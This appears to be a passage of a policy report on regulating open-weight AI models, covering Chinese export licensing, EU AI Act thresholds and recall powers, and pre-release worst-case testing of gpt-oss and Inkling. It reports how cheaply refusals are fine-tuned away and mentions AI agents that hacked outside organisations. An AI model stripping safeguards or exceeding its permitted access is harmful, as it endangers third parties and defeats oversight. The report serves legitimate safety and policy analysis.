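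China does not appear to have finalised the list by early December 2026. In the meantime, exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

| Activity | US Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (rescinded) | US order, June 2026 (lifted) | China's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreigner uses a hosted model | No licence | Licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Outside the draft |
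| A company sends closed weights abroad | Licence from 10^26 operations, with exceptions | Licence for the same two models | Licence if the technology is on the list |
| A developer publishes new weights | No licence | Not addressed | Apparently a simplified licence, if the technology is on the list |
| Someone shares weights that are already public | No licence | Not addressed | Exempt |

China's draft and the Diffusion Rule both leave hosted access unrestricted and exempt weights that are already public. They seem to differ on first publication, since the American rule let a developer publish any model without permission. If the Chinese draft offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, some new releases presumably need a licence, so officials could examine a model before anyone but its developer has a copy.

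How much this would help depends on what "simplified" means. If officials approve every application automatically, they will gain little more than a record of releases. If they test models for dangerous abilities, they could prevent harmful ones from spreading. They could also use the licence to favour particular companies or to withhold useful models from rival countries.

China already requires developers to pass a security assessment and register a model before offering it to the Chinese public, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser, who report that more than 700 large models had completed registration by the end of 2025. They take this as evidence that review before release is compatible with rapid development. The number of registrations shows that a government can process many applications, but not that the assessments detect dangerous abilities, since they also cover matters such as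 political content.

### The reason to publish early

An exemption for published technology gives developers a reason to publish before a control takes effect. For example, a government might announce that from 1 March developers will need a licence to publish models with advanced hacking abilities, but that models already public will be exempt. A company that waited to finish testing such a model in mid-March would then need a licence, which could take months or be refused. It could avoid this by publishing on 28 February, and the model would remain exempt even if the unfinished tests would have revealed a serious danger.

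This penalises the more careful company. Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. If a licensing deadline had fallen in that time, Z.AI would have had to apply for a licence, while a developer that published at once would not have needed one.

Under the Diffusion Rule, developers had a permanent incentive to publish, because publishing a model at any time removed it from export controls. Publication could also exempt other companies' models, since closed models weaker than the best open one needed no licence. In principle, a company could have published one strong model to export several slightly weaker ones without a licence.

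Few companies would have done this just to avoid paperwork. A company that sells access to a model loses much of that income if competitors can host it for free, and the rule never restricted selling hosted access. The incentive is stronger for developers that already intend to publish, or that make their money from chips or cloud computing. They lose little by releasing early, apart from the testing they skip.

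If China's interim registration applies to open releases, it may reduce the rush to publish before new rules take effect, because the ministry would know about a model before its developer published it. Registration alone would not stop the release. A government could also apply a new licence requirement from the day it announces the draft, leaving developers no time to publish first. To avoid penalizing developers that delayed release for testing, it could let those that had registered a model before that day finish their tests and publish under the old rules.

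## The European Union's compute threshold and its power to order withdrawal

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, whether or not they publish the weights. (The American Diffusion Rule's threshold was ten times higher.) The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026, and it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

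### Which duties an open release avoids

The rules apply to general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission adopted guidelines on these rules in July 2025 (DLA Piper, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules and bases its decisions on the guidelines, although they are not legally binding (CADE, *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*).

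According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, every provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

Free and open-source releases are exempt from some of these obligations. To qualify, a model's licence must let people use, modify and redistribute it, and the provider must publish the weights along with information about the model's design and use. CADE adds that the provider must not charge for the model. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI whose weights came out in July 2026, probably fails the licence test. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* reports that high-revenue companies need a separate agreement before selling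 access to it.

| Duty | Closed model | Free and open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
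| Risk testing and reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The relief saves a developer paperwork, and losing it would not greatly burden a large company. The Article 55 obligations in the last row, set out in Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), are far more demanding. They include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm.

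A model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. This test is relative, but Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meets it.

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the test or of learning that it will. A company usually knows before training starts how much compute it will use, so the Commission could hear about a large model months before release. The provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can reject the argument. But Article 52 does not require the provider to wait for an answer, so it could publish the weights the day after notifying the Commission.

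### Estimating training compute

For a language model, training compute is roughly 6 × active parameters × training tokens. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Many large models use only a small part of their weights for any one token, so the formula counts only the parameters that are active.

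DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the EU's threshold. Using the model's total of 671 billion parameters by mistake would give about 6 × 10^25, well over the threshold. The formula is approximate because it leaves out some of the work involved in processing long texts, but including that work would not triple the result.

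DeepSeek reported using about 2.7 million processor-hours for the main training run. To perform 3.3 × 10^24 operations in that time, each processor would have to average about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second, around a third of its top speed. That is a normal rate for a large training run, so the reported hours are consistent with the estimated number of operations.

Under the same formula, a 2026 model trained on 30 trillion tokens would reach the 10^25 FLOP threshold at about 56 billion active parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in total, according to ComplexDiscovery, so with that much training data it would reach the threshold if it used about 2% of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 5.5% of its parameters, so K3 is probably above the threshold.

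GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters. If it was trained on 30 trillion tokens, it would have to use more than 17% of those parameters for each token to exceed the EU's threshold. That is about three times DeepSeek-V3's share, so GLM-5.3, which CAISI called the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity, may fall below the threshold. However, the token count is an assumption, and the estimate leaves out the compute Z.AI used to have the model practise finding security flaws, which could be large.

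The calculation is simple because it needs only a few numbers. If the weights are public, outsiders can count the parameters, but they have to rely on the developer for the number of tokens. In November 2026, several campaign groups and researchers, including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders arguing that the EU should be able to verify claims about compute, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the letter.

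### Capable models below the line

A compute threshold of 10^25 can miss an open model that is close to the best closed ones. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, and Özcan and colleagues describe R1 as comparable to a closed OpenAI model from early 2025. Unless the further training took twice as much compute as V3 itself, R1 was also below the threshold, so the Act's presumption did not apply to it. Training has become more efficient since then, so a developer could now reach the same ability with less compute.

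Distillation lowers the figure further. Suppose a company trains a model with 30 billion active parameters on a trillion tokens written by a stronger model. The training takes 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. If the stronger model has 100 billion active parameters, writing the text takes another 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Recital 111 of the Act, part of its explanatory preamble, counts computation used to generate training data, so the total is 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 4% of the threshold. The recital does not mention the much larger amount of computation used to train the stronger model.

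Ansari pointed out that training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses when it answers. A provider can limit this computation on its own servers, but with an open model the limit is whatever hardware the user can afford.

The Act has an answer to these gaps, because the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces, lists what the Commission must consider. The criteria include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the results of capability tests and the number of registered users. (The last of these suits hosted models better, since nobody has to register to run a downloaded copy.)

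The duty to notify also applies to models below the compute threshold if they match the most advanced ones. In practice, a company can avoid this duty by not testing its model thoroughly or by concluding that the model is slightly behind.

Designation can correct the threshold's mistakes, but it is slow compared with a release. Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights two weeks after announcing the model. The Commission would have had to learn of the model, test it and decide to designate it within those two weeks to act before publication. Designation after publication still requires the provider to assess the model's risks and report serious incidents, and those findings could help defenders or lead the company to hold back its next model.

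The Commission can also change the threshold, and ComplexDiscovery reports that the Commission has said the figure is under review. A threshold of 3 × 10^24 would have covered DeepSeek-V3, but it would also cover more models with no dangerous ability, made by developers with less money for testing. The Commission estimates that training a model at the present threshold costs tens of millions of euros, so few universities or volunteer groups are near it. It might be better to use a lower threshold only to trigger a notice to the Commission, and to use capability tests to decide who has the heavier duties.

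### When someone who changes a model becomes its provider

Under the European Commission's guidelines, somebody who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The new provider's duties are limited to the modification. Without this rule, everyone who fine-tunes an open model could in theory become a provider with their own duties.

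A third of DeepSeek-V3's training compute is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, equivalent to training the whole model on another 4.9 trillion tokens. Hardly anyone who fine-tunes a model uses that much. According to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, if the original compute is unknown, the guidelines substitute a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other models. The Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose.

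This limit is generous to hobbyists such as Rijgersberg, who withdrew his Dutch model GEITje after BREIN's demand. He trained a model of 7 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens, which takes about 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP. If he released it today and could not establish how much compute was used to train the original model, his limit would be 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, almost eighty times what he used.

The rule protects ordinary adaptation well, but it also exempts the change that worries safety researchers most, the removal of a model's refusals. Anthropic's team removed GLM-5.3's refusals for about $4,400, while a third of the compute for a model at the threshold would cost millions of euros. Someone who publishes a version of GLM-5.3 without refusals is therefore not its provider under the guidelines, and has none of a provider's duties to test it or report incidents. Measuring changes by compute has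 this weakness because removing a safeguard takes much less compute than teaching a model a new skill.

Some developers may try to avoid the Act by excluding the EU in their licences. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that if a developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the model's provider instead. That company must then summarise the model's training data, which it may know very little about. A large business can decide not to use such a model, but a small one may not notice the clause until it has built its product.

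### What withdrawal and recall can reach

Article 93 allows the European Commission to "request" that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk only after evaluating the model and finding serious grounds for concern. Article 93 doesn't set that condition for withdrawal or recall, which need only be "necessary and appropriate", though a court would presumably expect good evidence for such a severe step.

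The AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the provider's commitments binding and close the matter. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses a request. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

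Open weights make the evaluation easier. Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts and require a provider to give them access to its model. If the weights are public, the experts can download them without asking the provider. They can also remove the safeguards and test the model without them, which the provider of a hosted model might resist.

Enforcing the result is much harder. The July 2026 amendment added several definitions to Article 3, but the definitions of withdrawal and recall still cover only AI systems. If the Commission asked a company to recall an open-weight model that 50,000 people had downloaded, the company could delete its own pages and stop serving the model through its app. It could also publish a signed notice with the hashes of the withdrawn files, write to the business customers it knows about, and ask repositories to remove mirrors. The Commission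 could set out these steps in a binding commitment, which would at least give "recall" a definite meaning.

Recipients of the model would not have to comply with a withdrawal order. Article 93 covers providers, and someone who re-uploads the files unchanged is not a provider because they did not develop the model. Article 3 also defines making a model available on the market as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", which would not describe most volunteers who keep mirrors. Its separate category for distributors covers only those who distribute AI systems, not models. Companies that have built the model into products are easier to act against, because national authorities have their own powers over dangerous AI systems.

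A withdrawal also applies only to the EU market. A provider could comply by blocking downloads from European addresses while leaving the model available elsewhere, and a single user outside the EU could then supply new European mirrors. The Commission would do better to seek worldwide removal as a voluntary commitment, which the provider may agree to if it accepts that the model is dangerous. If it doesn't accept this, a regional block will achieve little.

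The Commission may also have trouble reaching the provider. A foreign developer of a free and open-source model below the threshold does not have to appoint a representative in the EU, so the Commission may have no one there to send its request to. The Commission could designate the model as having systemic risk, which would restore the duty to appoint a representative, but an uncooperative developer might ignore that duty too.

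### What the law requires of repositories

A repository that stores other people's models is usually not their provider. Its main EU duties come from the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on companies that host or pass on what their users post. The law applies to any repository that offers services to people in the EU, even if the repository is based elsewhere.

A host is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but once it knows, it must quickly remove the content or block access to keep that protection. It must give people an electronic way to report illegal content, and a useful report has to explain why the content is illegal and give its exact address. If the host removes something, it must tell the uploader why. Larger platforms must also let uploaders challenge the decision and must suspend users who frequently post obviously illegal material.

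These duties would have helped with the likeness models that moved from Civitai to Hugging Face, at least where national law made the models themselves illegal. They would not have required Hugging Face to search for the files, because Article 8 of the Digital Services Act rules out any general obligation to monitor what users store. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks their services create. Hugging Face had 18 million users worldwide in September 2026, so it is probably below that level, although the official count can include visitors without accounts.

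Other laws determine what is illegal. If the Commission asked Z.AI to withdraw GLM-5.3, the request would bind Z.AI, but it would not obviously make a copy uploaded by a volunteer illegal. A notice that cited only the withdrawal might therefore not oblige Hugging Face to act. Hugging Face could still remove the copy under its own content policy, but it would have to give the uploader its reasons.

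The Digital Services Act also sets rules for official orders against particular content, but an authority can issue one only if another law allows it to. The AI Act gives the Commission no clear power to send such an order to a repository over a withdrawn model. Legislators could add that power and limit it to models that an evaluation has found severely dangerous. Repositories would then use hashes to block identical re-uploads, the easiest way to make a withdrawn model public again. Without the limit, the Commission could also order the removal of a harmless model whose developer had merely failed to publish a data summary.

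The clearest recent change is the AI Act's ban on "nudification" tools, which make fake nude pictures of real people. ComplexDiscovery reports that the July 2026 amendment added the ban. Someone who reports a ready-made application of this kind can now cite the ban, but it is less clear whether it covers an adapter file, which does nothing until a user loads it into other software.

### Enforcement since August 2026

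The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July. It postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, according to ComplexDiscovery. Providers of models put on the EU market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 and R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These channels may matter more for open models, whose providers can't monitor use themselves.

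Asked on 11 September about OpenAI agents that had broken into outside systems, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier raised the possibility of using Article 93, saying that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned recall publicly in connection with particular incidents. The Commission does not appear to have asked for the withdrawal of any model by early December.

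The known investigations concern hosted models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked other organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). In November the office asked both companies for more details, including the number of incidents and what they had changed as a result.

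Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. A provider of open weights can answer the first two much as OpenAI would, but it has little to say about the third. Özcan and colleagues write that the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models recognises this difficulty and encourages developers of open models to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users.

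Chang (2026), in *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models*, reported in October that the EU was testing Chinese open models to learn what they could and could not do. The tests seem to be part of the EU's cybersecurity work and need not lead to action under the AI Act, but they could supply the evidence for a designation.

Staffing will limit how many models the Commission can examine. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resources of its work (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). A team that size could study a handful of powerful models closely but could not test every derivative on Hugging Face, so it matters a great deal which models it examines.

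The investigations have also exposed a dispute about when the Act begins to apply. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market. Constantin reports that some lawyers conclude from this that the Commission has no authority over testing. The duty to notify is evidence against this reading, because it can arise as soon as a company knows that a model will cross the threshold. The Commission can wait until a hosted model is released and still have it changed or switched off. If the lawyers are right, the Commission would gain authority over an open-weight model only at release, when people can already download copies.

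## Worst-case testing before release: gpt-oss and Inkling

A safety test can stop an open-weight model from spreading only if the developer runs it before publishing the weights. OpenAI ran such tests on gpt-oss-120b, which it released in August 2025. Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's American AI company, ran them on Inkling in 2026. Both companies trained versions of their models to stop refusing harmful requests, measured what those versions could do, and concluded that publishing the weights would add little risk.

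### Testing the model an attacker would use

Developers of earlier open models had reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. OpenAI argues in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that those figures describe only the released version, which an attacker can change. In one of OpenAI's tests, a set of long questions about creating a biological threat, the released model's score gave no indication of what a modified version could do. Human experts score about 20% on this test, and the safety-trained gpt-oss scored about 0% because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a version to comply and to be better at biology, and that version beat the experts.

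In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) call the difference in dangerous ability between the two versions the "safety gap" and offer free software for measuring it. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, which reports results for Meta's Llama 3 models, finds that the gap often widens as models get larger.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without refusals appeared after its release. A pilot study reported by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point found almost no guardrails left on open models whose refusals had been removed. Developers can make refusals harder to remove, but Casper and colleagues warn that even if a model resists thousands of steps of further training, an attacker may need only minutes and tens of dollars to overcome that resistance.

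### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch. Acting as that attacker, it used its own best training methods to make one version of the model that almost never refused, and others that were as capable as possible in biology or in hacking. It released none of them. OpenAI's safety policy also covers AI that improves itself, but the company left this out of the testing because gpt-oss was far below a dangerous level.

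For comparison, OpenAI used its hosted model o3 and three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The main results come from the study and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Human score | Altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions about biological threats | Experts, about 20% | Above the experts |
| Virology troubleshooting | Average, 40% | Above the average |
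| Obscure practical knowledge in biology | Consensus of experts, 80% | Between 63% and 80% |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Median expert, 42% | Below the median |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | Strong expert, 36.4% | Below the expert |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Not measured | 3 points below o3 |
| Attacks on five simulated networks | Not measured | 0% without help |

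The altered model had extensive knowledge of biology but was poor at working out why experiments had failed. Most of its improvement in biology came from no longer refusing and from using a web browser. The extra training barely helped with hacking, because gpt-oss had never refused those tasks and mostly failed for more general reasons. It managed its time badly, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon.

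OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker working on their own computer could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws. On a live network, hundreds of failed attempts would probably attract attention.

### How the scores became a "High" or "not High" judgment

In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the study and concluded that the altered gpt-oss fell short of High in both biology and hacking. OpenAI calls this judgment holistic, meaning that it also considers how an attack might happen and which safeguards are available, rather than relying on a single score.

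The argument that the altered gpt-oss is below High depends largely on its doing worse than o3, which OpenAI had already placed below High, on nearly every test. But o3 itself was close to the High threshold. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's methods and noted that o3 had beaten the expert score on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all except the one on finding errors in published laboratory procedures. Less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had treated another hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

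In the online post *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results*, an outside commentator estimated the chance that a model would in retrospect count as High at about 25% for gpt-oss and 35% for o3. These are personal guesses, but the o3 estimate matters for OpenAI's reasoning, because gpt-oss being weaker than o3 is reassuring only if o3 was safe. The commentator expected the gpt-oss release to cause perhaps 2,000 deaths through bioterrorism, averaged over possible outcomes, but still judged that it would save more lives than it took in the long run.

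OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would make open models in general more dangerous. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the altered gpt-oss. OpenAI had not retrained the existing models or given them the same tools, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. The comparison therefore probably overstates the danger gpt-oss added, which strengthens the conclusion that it added little.

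But the answer depended heavily on timing. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, had compared the altered gpt-oss only with DeepSeek R1-0528, and found the altered model generally stronger, by about 3 to 5 points on average across four sets of questions. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing, and they closed most of the gap. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) dates Kimi K2 to July 2025, a month before gpt-oss. If OpenAI had released the same model in June, it would have had to say that gpt-oss somewhat advanced the open frontier in biology.

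### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines published Inkling's weights on 15 July 2026, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The model handles text, images and audio. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, gives its size as 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active for any one token, and its training data as 45 trillion tokens. By the formula that gave DeepSeek-V3's training compute, this comes to:

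6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

Inkling is therefore probably just above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

*A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how Thinking Machines' own staff tested Inkling and a smaller model, Inkling-Small. They tested the models' knowledge and practical skill in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also tested the models' responses to direct requests for harmful content, and to harmful prompts mixed with similar-looking innocent ones, in 17 languages.

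Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling. Scale AI tested for general misuse, and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, such as people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tested the model's weapons knowledge and hacking ability. Apollo Research looked for signs that it might deceive its users or sabotage their work. According to Thinking Machines, none found abilities that would meaningfully raise the risk above that of existing open models, or safeguards meaningfully weaker than theirs.

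Finally, the company trained variants of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the weapons and hacking tests. The variants performed about as well as existing open models. Thinking Machines also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. It concluded that the release was "not likely to add material risk" beyond that of open models people could already download.

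Thinking Machines held back the weights of Inkling-Small until it had finished testing that model. The weights are now public, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*. Testing the smaller model before release matters because it has less than a third of Inkling's parameters, so more people can afford to run it.

Outsiders have much less evidence for checking this assessment than they have for gpt-oss. Thinking Machines does not give scores, name the open models it used for comparison or say how much it spent on retraining. Willison found the model card, the document that describes a model's design and tests, much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories. The company also describes training its variants only to comply, whereas OpenAI then trained gpt-oss in dangerous skills as well. That second step matters for Inkling because Thinking Machines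 sells a service, Tinker, for teaching models new skills. Its conclusion is still plausible, because a model that is no better than its rivals in general is unlikely to become far more dangerous than they are after the same retraining.

### How hard the testers tried

Both companies reasoned that publishing the weights would add little risk if the most dangerous version of their model they could make was no worse than what people could already download. This reasoning holds only if attackers can't make a much more dangerous version than the companies did.

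OpenAI has fairly good evidence that they could not do so in 2025. It spent more than most criminals could and used methods few of them have. Three other ways of getting more out of the hacking model each raised its scores by at most four percentage points. In biology, taking the most common answer from many copies of the model did not help on the tests OpenAI tried.

The study also lists reasons why a determined team might do better. OpenAI used small training sets, gave the model only simple tools, and did not retrain it on a large body of new text, which could have restored knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. The hacking exercises included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Some results were uncertain by several percentage points, so the 3-point gap between the altered gpt-oss and o3 on professional hacking challenges may not be real.

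OpenAI's study did not cover attackers who build on a model that someone else has retrained for ordinary purposes, although such retraining is one of the main reasons for publishing weights. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss heavily for its own work and publishes the result. An attacker could start from that model without paying for the expensive training. The start-up would need to run its own tests before publishing, and it may not know that it should.

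Retraining is also only one way to change a model. Casper and colleagues list others, such as merging it with another model or removing parts of it, and note that researchers have not yet worked out which combinations of changes they need to test. A developer can't try everything, so the "worst case" is the worst version its staff managed to produce in the time they had.

### What later tools may add

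A test before release uses the tools available at the time, but the weights stay in circulation for years. Suppose a developer will not publish a model that scores 50 or more on some dangerous task, and its altered model scores 46. A year later, someone writes better software for directing the model, which adds 6 points. Every existing copy now exceeds the developer's limit with the same weights.

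The gpt-oss results suggest that this could happen. A browser had already improved the model's biology scores. Its hacking failures came largely from poor time management and tool use, some of which better software could correct. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained without material on biological threats could still answer questions about them when the researchers supplied the relevant text. A model that lacks dangerous knowledge may therefore gain some of it from a good search tool.

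The best open models have also become much more capable since OpenAI's study, in which no model broke into a simulated network unaided. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update. This suggests that developers should not apply a reassuring result from 2025 to a new release. It does not mean that gpt-oss has become more dangerous, because GLM-5.3 is a much stronger model.

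Developers could allow for tools that appear after release by requiring a clear margin below the threshold, and a wider one for abilities that depend heavily on tools. They could also repeat the tests on published models every few months. A bad result would come too late to recall the copies, but developers could warn the people who defend likely targets and hold back their next model.

### Who checks the developer

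OpenAI showed an early draft of its study to METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, an outside researcher. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. For example, it added training data on finding errors in laboratory procedures, which made its simulated attacker stronger.

METR's review was deliberately narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether to release the model. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its report to OpenAI for approval. METR says it made one material edit, removing references to an earlier draft of the study, and that its conclusions did not change.

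METR also asked OpenAI for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. This is the most serious gap in the process, because without the thresholds an outsider can check whether OpenAI tested the model properly but not whether the scores justified the decision. METR suggests publishing thresholds before the tests, or at least showing them to outside reviewers, so that a company can't adjust them after seeing the results.

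Özcan and colleagues go further, writing that OpenAI made its decision without external oversight. OpenAI had outside reviewers, but they could only advise, so the criticism is fair if oversight means the power to stop a release. Thinking Machines' four testers also worked by invitation, and the company's account summarises their findings in a few lines.

The American government does not seem to fill this gap. Its voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models, Tech Policy Press reported in August 2026. In the EU, Inkling's training compute should bring it under the AI Act's duties on systemic risk, so the AI Office could ask Thinking Machines for its unpublished scores.

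### When no comparable open model exists

If a model is more capable than every existing open model, its developer can't justify releasing it by comparing it with them. The developer has to judge whether the model's abilities are too dangerous to release, which is much harder than showing that similar abilities are already public. OpenAI at least did both for gpt-oss. Thinking Machines relied mainly on the comparison and acknowledges that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

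The comparison also gets easier to pass whenever a less careful company publishes a stronger model. Özcan and colleagues call it a moving target and note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable tests. Those releases became part of the baseline for the next developer. Each later release decision may be reasonable by itself, but together they let the least cautious developer set the limit for everyone.

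OpenAI warns about this in its study and advises developers to consider absolute risk as well. DeepSeek has since adopted tiers that depend on comparison with other models, so the problem applies to formal release policies too. A fixed upper limit on risk would help. A developer could rely on comparison with other open models below the limit, but would keep any model above it on its own servers, even if a rival had already published something as dangerous, at least until defenders had had time to prepare. The limit would reduce openness, and it would bring little immediate benefit if the rival's model was just as easy to use, so developers would have to adopt it together for it to do much good.

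### Widening access in stages

Thinking Machines proposes releasing models in stages when they are too risky to publish immediately. A small group would first use the model on the company's servers, then the public would get monitored access, and the company might eventually release the weights. At each stage, the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. It could stop at any stage, so some models might never be released openly.

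In the early stages, defenders could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their systems. Vetted defenders could also fine-tune it, as the winners of an American government contest did when they trained a model to find and repair software flaws. Vetted safety researchers could examine the weights directly. The company would then give the public monitored access and see how people tried to misuse the model while it could still block them.

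Hosted fine-tuning is particularly useful here because a service such as Tinker lets users modify a model while the company monitors what they do. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer using this stage to prepare for an open release will usually not want to restrict the training data, because it wants to see realistic misuse. Some users would therefore have a dangerous model until the developer shut it off, so the developer would have to monitor closely and act quickly.

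Other intermediate options are less practical. A developer can release most of a model and keep the rest on its own servers, but researchers have reconstructed small missing parts, and nobody knows how much of a large model it would have to hold back. A developer can also encrypt a model so that it works only with the developer's cooperation, but the models for which this is currently feasible have tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times fewer than Inkling.

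Axios reports that Inkling's full weights and the Tinker version were both available on launch day, so Thinking Machines did not take the model through the public stages. This is consistent with the plan if Inkling added no material risk, but the company has yet to show how it would hold back a model that did. It has not decided what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, how to treat uncertainty, what should pause the process or how to measure whether defenders are ready, though it promises a more detailed framework. The company also hopes to reduce some dangers by filtering the training data, as Moonshot has tried to do with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

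Competitors limit how long a staged release is useful. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on a general index of ability, according to Epoch AI. The UK's AI Security Institute sees this gap as time for defenders to prepare with the strongest closed models, The Decoder reports. If a company hosts a model for six months and a rival publishes an equally capable one after four, the last two months do little to keep the ability from attackers. Defenders therefore need to get access early and be able to install fixes within that time.

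### Testing in proportion to the risk

Few developers of open models test as thoroughly as OpenAI did. The RAND review *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing tests were mostly designed for closed models and miss the distinct risks of open ones. It proposes criteria for "proportional evaluation" and applies them to 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all of criteria PE1 to PE4, and most met none.

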